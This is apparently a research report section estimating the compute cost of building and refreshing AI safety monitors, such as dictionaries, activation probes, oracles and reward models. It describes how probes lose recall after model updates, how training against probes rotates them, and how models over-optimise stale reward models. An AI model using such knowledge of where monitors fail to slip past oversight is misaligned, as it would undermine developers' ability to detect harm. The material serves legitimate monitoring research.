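Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, works out the difference for a team training six dictionaries at a model's middle layer. In ordinary training the team runs the model halfway, once, and uses the saved activations six times, which costs half a forward pass per token. End-to-end training needs two forward passes and a backward pass, equal to about four forward passes in all, and it can't stop halfway or share the work among dictionaries. Six dictionaries then cost 24 forward passes per token:

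$$\underbrace{4}_{\text{extra passes}} \times \underbrace{2}_{\text{no early stop}} \times \underbrace{6}_{\text{no sharing}} = 48$$

The factor of 48 is an upper limit and covers only activation collection. Total compute grows by less because training the dictionary also takes compute, especially when the dictionary is large compared with the language model. The factor of six depends on how many dictionaries the team plans to train. If it wants only one, end-to-end training multiplies the compute for collecting activations by eight.

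Karvonen proposes training in the ordinary way and switching to the end-to-end method for the last 25 million tokens. In a run of 500 million tokens, this would lower the multiple over ordinary training from 48 to about 3.4. In Karvonen's experiments, this approach took about half as long as full end-to-end training, but Karvonen expects the time saved to exceed 90% for teams that work on larger models or share their activations.

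Testing time per dictionary also depends on how many dictionaries share the setup. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of eight tests for dictionaries, reports the one-time setup separately from the time for each dictionary. For dictionaries of about 16,000 features on the smallest Gemma 2 model, its table gives 152 minutes of setup and 110 minutes per dictionary on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. (The accompanying text gives 107 and 65 minutes, apparently because it leaves out one test.) By the table's figures, a team would need 262 minutes to test one dictionary, or about 115 minutes each to test thirty.

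Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 dictionaries, 30 for each of three models, and reported "amortized" minutes per dictionary. They don't make clear whether they spread the setup time over the dictionaries or left it out. With 30 dictionaries per model, the difference is small: about five minutes in 115, based on the timings from *SAEBench*. But someone who used such a figure to plan a test of one new dictionary could underestimate the time by two and a half hours.

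### Dictionaries for the largest models

The compute used to build dictionaries is harder to estimate for commercial models. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic has not published the model's dimensions. If they matched those of Gemma 2 9B, training this one dictionary would have taken about $2.2\times10^{23}$ FLOPs, or 120,000 H100-hours. That is 32 times the 9-billion-parameter estimate and half the pretraining compute of Gemma 2 9B. The true figure could easily be a few times higher or lower.

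OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a dictionary of 16 million features trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. It plots the compute for its scaling experiments as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute, on an axis labelled from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth. OpenAI has never published the pretraining compute, so outsiders can't convert these fractions into FLOPs, but they can roughly estimate the compute for the large dictionary. If GPT-4's activation vectors had 8,192 entries, as in Llama-3.3-70B, training it would take about $6\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, as much as all of Gemma Scope. Software that skips inactive features would reduce this to around a sixth.

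FLOP counts can leave out large differences in what it costs to collect activations. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The activations filled about 33 terabytes after compression. The model uses about 32 billion parameters on each token, so the forward passes take roughly $1.9\times10^{20}$ FLOPs. They would take nearly a year at 100 tokens per second, which Goodfire gives as an example of naive throughput, and little more than a day at 30,000 tokens per second. Goodfire reached speeds of that order by using the inference software that companies run to serve models to customers. The slower run would cost more in hardware rental, even though it uses the same number of FLOPs.

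Developers also differ in how much text they use to train a dictionary. Alibaba Cloud reports that it trained the dictionaries in Qwen-Scope, a 2026 release for seven of its Qwen models, on 0.5 billion tokens. Gemma Scope used up to 16 billion, and OpenAI used 40 billion. Training compute for a dictionary of a given size is proportional to the number of tokens, so this choice alone can change the compute 80-fold, and a suite that took less compute may just have been trained for less time.

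### Models that explain activations

Some newer auxiliary models are language models that describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether the text has a positive tone. They inserted the activations into the prompt and trained small added weight matrices, called adapters, on about a million examples, or 65 million tokens. Training took 10 H100-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on the similar H200 for Llama-3.3-70B.

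An oracle therefore takes far less compute to build than a cross-layer transcoder. The Qwen3-8B run also shows that converting FLOPs to hours can underestimate training time. By the $6ND$ rule, the run needs about $3\times10^{18}$ FLOPs, which an H100 at 50% of its peak speed would finish in less than two hours. The actual run took more than five times as long. Ameisen and colleagues' estimate in hours uses the same kind of conversion, so a real transcoder run might also take longer.

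Later work can reuse such a recipe. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B as a comparison, using another team's method and data mix. The run covered 22.6 million tokens, or about $3.7\times10^{18}$ FLOPs by the same rule, which is a hundredth of the estimate for the smaller transcoder. This figure doesn't include the other team's earlier work to develop the recipe.

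Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, take much more compute to build. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written explanation, and a second, shortened copy tries to recover the activation from the explanation alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained both copies with reinforcement learning, rewarding explanations that allowed an accurate reconstruction. For the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 H100-hours. That figure excludes the earlier stage, in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote summaries of text snippets and the team fine-tuned both copies on them.

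In use, the explaining model writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads. Since it is as large as the protected model, reading every token of a conversation takes roughly 500 times as much compute as processing the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) rules out large-scale monitoring during training for the same reason. The compute needed to run this method is a larger obstacle than the compute needed to build it, whereas nearly all the compute for the 1,000-feature monitor went into the build.

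### From one run to a whole project

Most of these figures cover the training of a finished component. They are good evidence of its scale and a lower bound on the compute a team used, but the rest of a project can use much more. The clearest evidence comes from academic papers that itemise their hardware hours.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that training a transcoder for a single layer usually takes about 3 H200-hours. All the training runs and sweeps on one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 H200-hours, because the study's purpose was to compare designs. A team that adopted the winning settings could skip most of that compute, though this might not hold for an unfamiliar model.

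The ratio varies widely. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) estimates 500 A100-hours, plus another 100 for preliminary experiments, an increase of a fifth. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used about 48 H100-hours to train its main set of dictionaries for language models and another 500 to 650 to test them at many points during training. It estimates that the whole project used two to three times the compute of the items it lists, which works out to between 1,200 and 2,300 hours. The 48 hours of training are at most 5% of that total. This is probably an extreme case, since the paper is about testing.

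*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) gives one total for its transcoders, about 800 hours on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, including debugging. This is a fairer account of what the team spent, but another team starting with working code can't tell from it how much to budget. Listing debugging and final training separately would meet both needs.

Hardware hours from one project are also a poor guide to another's. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) trained two dictionaries on the same text, at the same layer number and with the same ratio of features to activation entries. The Qwen3-1.7B dictionary took 116 A100-hours and the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B dictionary took 352. The second model has shorter activation vectors, so by the $6ND$ rule its dictionary should have needed only about half the compute. The rule doesn't explain the difference, which may come from how efficiently the work ran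 on eight GPUs instead of four.

The compute used to label a dictionary's features is easy to overlook. Training only gives the features numbers, so someone has to find out what they stand for. Researchers usually give this job to a language model, often through a paid service whose compute doesn't appear in their own hardware hours. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Claude as a judge in one of its evaluations, counting only the configurations whose results it published. If a 70-billion-parameter model read 2,000 tokens for each of Gemma Scope's 30 million features, it would use about $8\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, or 14% of the compute for the suite itself.

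Staff time may well be the largest cost that developers leave out. At the efficiency and price assumed earlier, Gemma Scope's $6\times10^{22}$ FLOPs correspond to about 34,000 H100-hours, or $85,000, which is probably less than Google pays one research engineer in a year. Lieberum and colleagues describe the project as a significant engineering challenge, and the announcement credits more than 30 people by name without giving the time they spent. If only five of them worked on it for six months, their pay would have been several times the compute cost.

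## Whether probes and dictionaries survive a change of model

Much of what those engineers produced, such as the training code and tests, will also work with later models, but dictionaries and probes may not. How much a developer has to rebuild depends mainly on how the new model was made.

A probe computes a score $w^\top h$ from an activation vector $h$. Suppose a second model behaves exactly like the first, but its activations are $h' = Th$, where $T$ is a rotation. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed note in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) that such pairs are possible. The old probe would then compute $w^\top Th$, which may be meaningless. The rotation preserves all the information but changes its direction, so a new probe with the vector $Tw$ would reproduce the old scores exactly.

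Fine-tuning starts from the old weights and usually changes them only a little, so the new model's coordinates stay mostly aligned with the old ones. A new pretraining run starts from random weights, so its coordinates have no fixed relation to those of an earlier model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The probes did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and the same vector length. Models of different sizes in the same family also come from separate training runs, but the developer typically uses similar data and a similar design, so a simple map between them is more likely to work.

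### A fine-tune of the same base

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) provide the early evidence on dictionaries in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They trained dictionaries on a middle layer of three small language models and their fine-tuned chat versions, then swapped the dictionaries between each model and its chat version. To test each swap, they replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text.

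The chat version of Mistral-7B had a prediction loss of 1.70 without a dictionary, 1.78 with its own dictionary and 1.80 with the base model's. The base model's dictionary used more active features per token, 126 instead of 101, and explained 61% of the variance in the activations instead of 69%. Results for a small Qwen model were similar. On the first version of Gemma 2B, however, the base model's dictionary failed badly, raising the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12. Fine-tuning had changed that model's weights by an unusually large amount.

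These figures leave out a small group of very large activations, under 1% of the total, that mostly occur at the first token of a text. With them included, the base dictionary explained only 32% of the variance in Mistral's chat model. Kissane and colleagues then fine-tuned the dictionary on 5 million tokens from the chat model, which raised the figure to 65%. A dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens reached 69%. Fine-tuning used about 0.6% as many tokens and recovered most of the quality, on a first attempt without tuning the settings. A similar refit of the small Qwen model's dictionary, on 2.5 million tokens, reached 74%, against 76% for one trained from scratch. But Kissane and colleagues tested only one layer of each model, on ordinary web text, and didn't check whether people could still interpret the features.

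Google used the same method for Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues started each chat dictionary from the matching base dictionary and fine-tuned it on conversations, using prompts from two public datasets and responses from the Gemma models. They report that this speeds up training and makes it easier to compare the two versions of a model feature by feature. They also cite Kissane and colleagues as showing that features stay interpretable, although the earlier work did not check this. This is the largest known use of the method, but the paper does not report training compute, so it does not help estimate the method's cost.

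(Researchers who want to study what fine-tuning changed can also train one dictionary on both models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, work with dictionaries of this kind, called crosscoders. They make the comparison easier but don't avoid the training.)

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* has the most systematic evidence on probes. It tests probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusals on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each probe stayed frozen while the model went through one of twelve updates. The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Across six layers and five versions of each probe, the study made 2,520 comparisons.

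Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to reduce the resources needed to run it, did little harm to the probes. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of those comparisons and never dropped below 0.70. Fine-tuning with adapters caused a drop of at least 0.05 in 43% of comparisons, and in 54% when the adapters were trained on a quantized model. About one in seven probes on fine-tuned models ended up below 0.70. The frequency of large drops also varied by topic, from 8% of comparisons for refusal probes to 57% for private-information probes.

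The information had mostly survived, since new probes trained on the updated activations in 42 cases typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. The study also tested a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map $A$ from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe $w$ to the mapped activations, which gives the score $w^\top A h'$. This recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, the study's threshold for a repair, in all 111 comparisons that needed it, and typically recovered much more. Private-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to their original level of about 0.855.

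These updates used small adapters on models of at most 7 billion parameters, and a commercial developer may change a model much more between versions. The probes in the study's main tests also read only the prompt. In a smaller check, probes that read the model's responses lost 0.08, compared with 0.03 for probes that read prompts.

Reusing a probe is harder when the developer uses its score in training, because the model can then learn to change whatever the probe measures. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), probes refitted during such training were at angles of up to about 90 degrees to the originals, at which point the two sets of weights have almost nothing in common. Newly fitted linear probes could still detect harmful responses, but a developer who trains this way has to refit throughout the run and should count those refits in the training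 compute.

### Another size in the same family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned a pair of linear maps between two models from the same family, one from the small model's activations to the large model's and one back. They call the pair a stitch. Putting the downward map $P_\downarrow$ in front of a small model's dictionary and the upward map $P_\uparrow$ behind it gives a dictionary for the large model:

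$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}P_\downarrow, \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = P_\uparrow W_{\text{dec}}$$

The biases change in a similar way. Without further training, the transferred dictionary works poorly. It left as much as 42% of the variance unexplained when moved from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to the 9-billion-parameter one. This is partly because the small model's vectors have 2,304 entries and the large model's have 3,584, so the transferred features can cover at most 2,304 of the large model's dimensions.

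The transferred dictionary was useful as a starting point for training, though. Starting from a dictionary for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, Chen and colleagues reached about 90% explained variance on the 160-million-parameter model with 30–50% fewer FLOPs than training from scratch. This count includes training the stitch, but it assumes that the activations already exist and leaves out the compute used to train the small model's dictionary. For the smallest dictionaries, the stitch took more compute than it saved. The percentage saved may not hold for models a thousand times larger.

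Probes moved more easily between models. On average over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model did about as well on the larger one as a probe trained on that larger model. Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, gave less consistent results. Vectors meant to make Gemma answer in another language worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models had similar effects on the 8-billion-parameter model in most cases.

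Chen and colleagues also sorted dictionary features into those that respond to sentence structure and those that respond to meaning. Structural features transferred fairly consistently between models, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Most safety monitors detect meaning, so a good average across all features is little evidence that the one a monitor needs will transfer well.

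Bakker and Louizos transferred probes across the widest gap in model size, using a method described below. On general-knowledge questions, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained directly on the larger model. Transfer from the large model to the small one was near chance.

### A new pretraining run

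Different families need a map too, and developers can fit one on ordinary text. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran 12,800 short pieces of Wikipedia text through pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters each. They then fitted linear maps between the activations. If $M$ and $b$ predict the old model's activations $h_A$ from the new model's $h_B$, then

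$$w_A^\top h_A \approx w_A^\top(Mh_B + b) = (M^\top w_A)^\top h_B + \text{constant}$$

so $M^\top w_A$ is a probe for the new model. Nobody has to label anything.

For truthfulness and sentiment, the new model's own probes scored an AUROC of about 0.97. The transferred probes scored between 0.88 and 0.93, which keeps 81–91% of the AUROC above chance. These percentages understate the loss because AUROC compresses differences near the top. On a scale that measures the separation between the two classes, the transferred probes kept 65–79%. Steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect.

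Fitting the map takes little compute, but it may not take less than refitting the probe. If the texts average 25 tokens, running both models over them and the additional 3,200 used to tune the fit takes about as much compute as running one similar-sized model over the high-stakes probe's training messages. A developer who kept those labelled messages can train a new probe on the new model's activations for them, with no loss from the map. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this takes about $1.1\times10^{17}$ FLOPs, or four minutes on one H100 at half its peak speed.

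The transfer is worth more when the old labels don't apply to the new model. A label such as "this message describes a medical emergency" stays valid for any model, but one such as "the model's answer to this question was wrong" depends on the model, so a refit needs new answers and new labels. Transfer also helps when the owner of private labelled text won't share it.

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map altogether. They choose several hundred example texts, called anchors, and run them through both models. They then describe each new activation by its angle to every anchor:

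$$R(x) = \left[\arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_1)}{\|g(x)\|\|g(a_1)\|},\ \ldots,\ \arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_k)}{\|g(x)\|\|g(a_k)\|}\right]$$

Here $g(x)$ joins the activations from every layer into one long vector. A rotation leaves the angles unchanged, and the list has $k$ entries whatever the model's size, so the same probe can take the list as input on any model. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on some models and applied them unchanged to others. They chose the source probe that did best on the remaining labelled models.

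| Task | Ordinary probe trained on the new model | Anchored probe trained on the new model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, curated prompts | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe responses, real chat prompts | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

*AUROC, averaged over several target models.*

The averages are good for a probe that has seen no labels from the new model, especially on maths, but some transfers failed without any obvious warning. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred maths probe scored 0.524, barely above chance. A probe trained on that model's own answers scored about 0.785, so the information was present but the old probe couldn't use it. A developer could discover such a failure only by collecting labelled answers from the new model, which is much of the work that transfer was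 supposed to save.

This method also moves some of the compute from refreshing the probe to running it. Comparing one token with 600 anchors on Llama-3.1-8B takes about $1.6\times10^8$ FLOPs. That is only 1% of a forward pass, but an ordinary linear probe on one layer needs about 8,000 FLOPs. The serving software must also expose every layer's activations.

No method transfers dictionaries between separately trained language models with as little compute. The closest alternative is to train one dictionary for several models from the start. In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) did this for two image encoders and a text encoder, forcing all three to activate the same features for the same content. Concepts overlapped across encoders by 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for an earlier shared dictionary. People could then label each feature once for all the models,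 but each model has its own dictionary encoder and decoder, so adding a successor would require training at least those two parts.

### Building a cheaper dictionary

A developer who can't transfer a dictionary can build a simpler one. Leask and colleagues' method, ITDA, uses a list of actual activations from the model as its dictionary. The algorithm approximates each new activation using those already on the list. It picks the entry that matches best, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats for a fixed number of steps. If the remaining error is above a threshold, it adds the new activation to the list.

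The method uses no gradient descent, and the list stops improving after about 1.2 million tokens, whereas the standard dictionaries in the comparison had trained on hundreds of millions. According to the abstract, training takes 1% as long as the standard method, but the reported times for GPT-2 small are 8 minutes against two to eight hours, or 2–7%. That is still a large saving for a team that expects to rebuild often.

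ITDA's main drawback is quality. On two Pythia models, it generally reconstructed activations better than the original type of sparse autoencoder but worse than more recent ones, and on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model it did substantially worse than standard dictionaries. ITDA also takes more compute to run. In a straightforward implementation, the algorithm compares the activation with the whole list once for every active feature, so 40 active features take roughly 40 times the compute of an ordinary encoder. Tracking only 1,000 chosen features doesn't save compute, because the strength of each feature depends on which others the algorithm picked first.

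Each entry is labeled with the prompt and token that produced it, so a developer can run the same prompts through a new model to get matching entries. But a label may not indicate what its entry responds to. In a dictionary for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, an entry produced by the word "surprising" responded to words about surprise, while one produced by the word "a" responded to offers of help with homework.

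Leask and colleagues also built a dictionary for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They didn't run the standard benchmarks on either large model, because collecting enough activations for the tests would have taken too much compute. One pass of the larger model over the million tokens used to build its dictionary takes about $8\times10^{17}$ FLOPs, or less than half an hour on one H100 if the model could fit in its memory. When building a dictionary takes this little compute, testing it takes more.

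### Labels, thresholds and tests

Relabelling can easily take more compute than refitting. If a 70-billion-parameter model reads 2,000 tokens per feature, as assumed earlier, labelling all the features of the 2-million-feature transcoder in the worked example takes $5.6\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, or one and a half times the transcoder's training compute. Refitting it on 0.6% of the original tokens takes about $2\times10^{18}$ FLOPs.

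Whether the developer has to relabel every feature depends on how many change meaning during the refit, a count that Kissane and colleagues left to future work. If a monitor uses 1,000 features, the developer needs to check only those, which takes $2.8\times10^{17}$ FLOPs, but a research team that wants to search the whole dictionary may need to check a large sample of its features.

For probes, the threshold for raising an alarm is a bigger concern. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* also reports recall, the share of true cases a probe catches, at a false-positive rate of 1%:

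| Probe | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −0.100 |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −0.117 |
| Private information | −0.089 | −0.067 |
| Refusals | −0.005 | −0.033 |

*All twelve updates together, including quantization.*

The high-stakes probe's AUROC barely changed, but the probe typically caught about 12 fewer of every 100 high-stakes messages at that false-positive rate. Bakker and Louizos likewise found larger losses in recall than in AUROC when they moved probes between models. A developer who checks only AUROC could miss a serious drop in recall.

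Setting a new threshold requires many harmless messages. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 produces about ten false alarms, which is enough to estimate the rate only to within about a third. This takes little compute, but someone must check that the messages are harmless and resemble what users now send.

Developers also need to repeat tests of accuracy and resistance to attacks, whichever method they used for the refresh. Predictions can help them decide which tests to run first. The model-update study trained a predictor on facts known before an update, such as the type of update and the probe's original accuracy. When the budget allowed retesting only 30% of the probes, ranking them by predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than a simple lookup based on past averages. The study recommends using the predictor to set priorities, but still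 advises retesting after every fine-tune.

Dictionaries need tests of usefulness as well as reconstruction. Karvonen's experiments give a reason, although they didn't move dictionaries between models. End-to-end fine-tuning on the last 25 million tokens closed 20–50% of the gap in prediction loss between the original activations and the reconstructions, but on tests of what people can do with the features, some scores rose and others fell. A developer who judged a refit by prediction loss alone could end up with a dictionary that is worse for its intended use.

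### Refresh cost as a share of the first build

For dictionaries, the published experiments support rough estimates of training compute:

| Change to the protected model | Method | Share of the first build's training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune of the same base | Short refit | 1–10% | 0.6% of the tokens on Mistral-7B |
| Another size in the family | Training from a stitched dictionary | 50–70% | Pythia, 160 million parameters |
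| New pretraining run | Training from scratch | About 100% | No demonstrated shortcut of equal quality |
| Any change | ITDA | 1–7%, with lower quality | GPT-2 small and Pythia |

*The shares exclude relabelling and testing. A build for a larger model also costs more in absolute terms.*

The range for a fine-tune starts slightly above the measured 0.6% and extends to 10% because two successful refits, each at a single layer of a fairly small model, are weak evidence. The sparsest dictionary in Karvonen's experiments had not fully converged after 25 million tokens, so some refits will need longer. If fine-tuning changes a model as much as it changed the first Gemma 2B, the developer may have to start again and use the full 100%.

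These shares make a large difference in the amortization example, where a dictionary monitors 10 billion tokens a month for a year. Refreshing the dictionary every two months, each time with 1% of the compute used to build it, brings the total to 0.64 forward passes per token, compared with 0.61 for no refreshes and 3.65 for full rebuilds.

Probes don't fit the same table, because refitting one on stored text repeats close to 100% of the compute of a single clean build but costs very little. For the high-stakes probe, that compute would cost about 15 cents at the rental price assumed earlier, against about $7,000 for the whole project. If the labels depend only on the text and the old tests still apply, a refresh costs well under 1% of the project, plus staff time. If people have to label the new model's responses and write new attacks, it could cost nearly as much as the first build. Most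 real cases probably fall between these, and testing accounts for most of the difference in cost.

None of these estimates comes from a frontier model. The update study tested models only up to 7 billion parameters, and the compute saving from stitching was measured on far smaller models. Gemma Scope 2 covered models up to 27 billion parameters but did not report how much compute its refits took. Anthropic has refitted a probe for a later Claude model, but there appears to be no published comparison, for any model of that class, of the compute needed to refresh a probe or dictionary with the compute needed to build it. Outsiders often can't choose the right row of the table for a commercial model, because developers seldom say whether a new version is a fine-tune of the last one or a new pretraining run.

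## Whether reward models and classifiers survive a change of model

Reward models and external classifiers read text, so replacing the protected model can't leave them mismatched with its internal activations, as it can a probe. They can still become less accurate if the new model's answers no longer resemble their training data. A probe moved to an unrelated model usually performs at chance, which even a small test will show. A reward model, however, may score most unfamiliar answers correctly and a few very badly, and measuring its accuracy on old data won't reveal those errors.

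A model's output can change during training as well as between releases. When a developer trains a model to earn high scores from a reward model, the training changes the answers that model gives, so the reward model can go out of date within a single run.

### Optimising against a fixed reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell.

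With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from where they started, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and training beyond that point makes the answers worse.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. Suppose the longer answer was better in every training comparison. The reward model learns to favour length, and the language model learns to write longer answers. Eventually its answers are longer than any the reward model trained on, and the extra words no longer help.

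The usual remedy is to stop, collect comparisons between the new answers, and train another reward model. If a developer uses $k$ reward models in turn, each for an equal part of the distance, the formula predicts a gain of $\beta d\log k$. Going from one reward model to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four, while the amount of data collection and training rises in proportion to $k$. This prediction assumes the constants stay the same in every round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining, again with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimization shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and improvements began to level off after three rounds.

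A developer could instead collect more comparisons at the start. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on what that can achieve in a simplified model:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread in the answers' true quality, and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. Doubling the useful $K$ requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by about 9% if $p$ is 1, and by about 20% if $p$ is 0.001. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation.

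The proof assumes that whoever chooses which answers to compare knows nothing about their quality. Fresh comparisons between an improved model's answers break that assumption, so the limit doesn't apply to repeated refits. This is probably why developers keep paying for them.

### Fresh comparisons for each version

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an early family of open-weight chat models, reports that annotators compared about 1.4 million pairs of answers in weekly batches while Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model. Each improvement changed the kind of answers the model gave, and Meta warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly without training on the new kind. Meta therefore collected comparisons using the latest versions before each new round of tuning.

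The best measurements of this decline come from a later Meta product, a chat service in which users create AI characters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the service's model, all fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 70B. After each batch of comparisons, the researchers trained a new reward model on all the data collected so far, and they tested each reward model on every batch.

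| Latest data in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| 18 October | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| 18 November | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| 29 December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

*Share of pairs ranked correctly in finished conversations. Chance is 0.5.*

The September reward model lost about two-thirds of its advantage over chance within a month. When annotators chatted with the characters live, it scored 0.608 on its own batch and between 0.500 and 0.513 on later ones. Each refit restored accuracy on the newest batch, with little or no loss on the older ones.

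A change in the protected model may not explain the whole decline. Meta added image generation to the service after launch, and users may have started talking about different things. The annotation guidelines stayed largely the same, so a change in them does not explain the decline.

The service also had a clear case of over-optimization. The reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. In a week-long trial with real users, a measure of how much they used the service fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. (Its measure of success was engagement, which is not the same as safety, but a reward model trained for safety could fail in the same way.)

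Some rewards go out of date more slowly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on problems with known answers and checked the reward on all 25,600 responses. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so the model did not learn to exploit the reward. However, the run was short, the model was small, and correctness is easier to judge than whether a conversation is engaging.

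Some recent methods refit the reward model during training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates an auxiliary reward model at every iteration, because one trained only on early outputs may misjudge later ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also feeds the protected model's activations into the reward model. That may help the reward model stay accurate as the protected model changes, but it makes the reward model depend on one model's coordinates, as a probe does, and so loses the main advantage of reading text.

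### Matching the reward model to the protected model

A developer moving to a new protected model might hope to download a good reward model instead of training one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RewardBench 2* with a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT from the Allen Institute for AI, by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks.

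| Reward model's starting point | Source of comparisons | Benchmark score | Tasks after training | Best of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, alone or with Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, alone or with Skywork | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

*Three deliberately poor reward models are left out. The last two columns average different sets of tasks.*

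The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but produced the smallest gains in training. Differences in training data can't explain this, because a Llama-based reward model trained only on the Tulu comparisons led to a score of 56.4, while two Tulu-based ones with the same data and settings led to 59.5 and 60.3. Llama Instruct and Tulu are both fine-tunes of the same base model, so a shared pretraining run was not enough to prevent the gap. The test covered only three mismatched reward models and one protected model, all with the same tokenizer.

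The mismatch caused no visible harm when the reward model only picked the best of 16 answers. Picking from so few keeps the output close to what the model would have written anyway. A reward model that selects answers on live traffic may therefore be easier to reuse than one used to train the model.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) offer a partial theoretical explanation in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They show in a simplified setting that a wrong score has little effect on training if the model hardly ever produces the answer being scored. The same error can matter a great deal for a model that produces that answer often. A reward model's errors can therefore be harmless for one protected model and damaging for its successor, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

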